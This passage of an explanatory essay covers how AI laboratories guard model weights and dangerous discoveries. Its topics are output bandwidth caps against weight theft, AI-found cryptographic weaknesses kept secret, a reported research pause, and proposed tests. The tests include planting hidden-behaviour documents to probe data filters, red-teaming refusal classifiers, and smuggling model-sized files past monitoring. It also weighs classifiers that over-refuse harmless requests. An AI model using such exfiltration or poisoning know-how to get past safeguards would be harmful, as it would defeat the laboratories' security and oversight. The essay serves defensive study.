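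A cap on outgoing data is harder to set for computers that also serve customers. If a token takes up about four bytes, 1 megabyte per second can carry 250,000 tokens per second, or 50 for each of 5,000 users. A service with a million simultaneous users would need 200 megabytes per second, and a thief using all of that capacity could copy a terabyte of weights in less than an hour and a half. The laboratory should therefore cap each group of machines separately. If 2,000 servers shared the traffic equally, each would need only 0.1 megabytes per second, and copying the weights through one server would take about 116 days.

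Anthropic announced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025, when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4. It said it eventually wanted limits low enough that a thief who had broken into much of its network would still struggle to finish the theft before someone noticed.

A bandwidth cap cannot protect secrets that fit in a small file. The 1,000 answers that may be enough for distillation might take up 10 megabytes, which would pass through a limit of 1 megabyte per second in ten seconds. A written account of a mathematical discovery could get through in less than a second.

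### When a correct answer is the danger

In late 2026, laboratories had to decide what to do with such discoveries. Earlier that year, they could publish them without much risk. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

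Some results of this kind are easy to verify. Matthew Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the code for a complete attack and see whether it recovers secret keys and signs chosen messages. Subtler results, such as the one on AES, may need a Lean proof, and an expert still has to confirm that the theorem matches the intended claim.

On 30 November, Anthropic published machine-checked results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new standards meant to resist quantum computers. The attack it described would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. Two days later, the NSA called for an immediate speed-up in adopting the new standards. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the agency cited private disclosures from AI companies. Officials added the same day that there was no "immediate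 and widespread threat".

The private discoveries were separate from the lattice papers. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly told the government, restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

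Checking that outputs are correct does not prevent this kind of harm. If an AI model invents a court case, a lawyer who checks it can throw it away. But an attack on encryption is dangerous only if it works, because it could then expose bank transfers and private messages, so the laboratory should start to worry when an attack passes the check. It can still check whether the output would be safe to publish. If not, the laboratory has to limit who can see the result and who can ask the model for another one.

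Outsiders can sometimes verify a result that is kept secret. Someone at the NSA could choose a message and ask a laboratory to forge a signature on it. If the signature were valid, the agency would know that the attack worked without learning how. This test is less useful for a partial weakness, because experts would need to see the argument to judge how serious the weakness is. Restricting who sees the argument then leaves fewer people to find mistakes in it.

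### The reported request for a pause

Some officials reportedly wanted more than secrecy. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the laboratories to pause this line of research, and that it is unclear whether they all did. The companies had not broken the encryption in question but thought they plausibly could with enough compute, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause. The joint statement did not announce a pause.

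Pausing would restrict inputs in an unusual way, by withholding the prompts and compute that lead to a discovery. A thief cannot steal a result that nobody has produced, just as a thief cannot steal data that a company never collected.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who also worked on undetectable backdoors and the filtering theorem, opposes a slowdown. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) welcomes closer coordination with the government and accepts that companies may need to delay disclosure while people fix their systems. But she distinguishes being cautious about disclosing discoveries from slowing discovery. She argues that people trust cryptography because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, so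 slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that, and the two laboratories cited it in their statement.

Who is right depends largely on how soon someone else would make the same discoveries. If a rival is only a few months behind, a pause mostly deprives defenders of a warning. Anthropic and OpenAI have used their warning to move up plans to replace their own encryption, from several years away to the first half of 2027. If a rival is years behind and could catch up only by stealing the work, a pause looks better, especially since the laboratories are largely responsible for their own security. Secrecy helps only until people have replaced the weak encryption, and it doesn't protect messages that a spy has already recorded and might decrypt later.

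Goldwasser's position seems the more reasonable one for weaknesses that defenders can fix, because they can't fix a weakness they don't know about. It would be harder to justify for a discovery with no known remedy.

### Experiments that would compare the controls

Laboratories could resolve much of this uncertainty by attacking their own controls. To test a data filter, staff could plant documents designed to teach a model a harmless hidden behaviour at several points in the data supply, without telling the people who run the filter. They would count how many documents got past the filter and check whether the finished model had learned the behaviour. They could also train models far larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*, with and without data filtering, let them search the web, and measure how much each helps a biologist with a safe practice task.

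To compare classifiers, a laboratory could run the same attempts at misuse against three versions of a chatbot, with a classifier that reads the prompt, the answer, or both. All three should be set to refuse the same share of harmless requests, since any filter can block more misuse by refusing more of everything. If none of 3,000 attempts succeeded, the 3/n rule would put the success rate of similar attempts below about 1 in 1,000. But attackers learn from their failures, so the laboratory should also record how many hours skilled testers need to bypass each version. It should also record how often each version refuses requests from biologists and security researchers.

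To test the protection of its weights, the laboratory could hire a team to smuggle out a file of random numbers as large as the model. A cap on outgoing data that delays the thief by 11.6 days is enough if the security staff notice after two days. If they take 20 days, the laboratory needs a lower cap or better monitoring.

The cryptography findings are harder to test because the laboratories cannot publish them yet. They could publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each one to prove later that they knew about the weakness by that date. Once people have replaced the vulnerable encryption, the laboratories could publish the findings and compare the dates with those of any independent discoveries. A gap of a few months would suggest that a pause would have gained little, while a gap of several years would support the officials who reportedly wanted one. The comparison would still miss any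 discovery that a rival government had made and kept secret.
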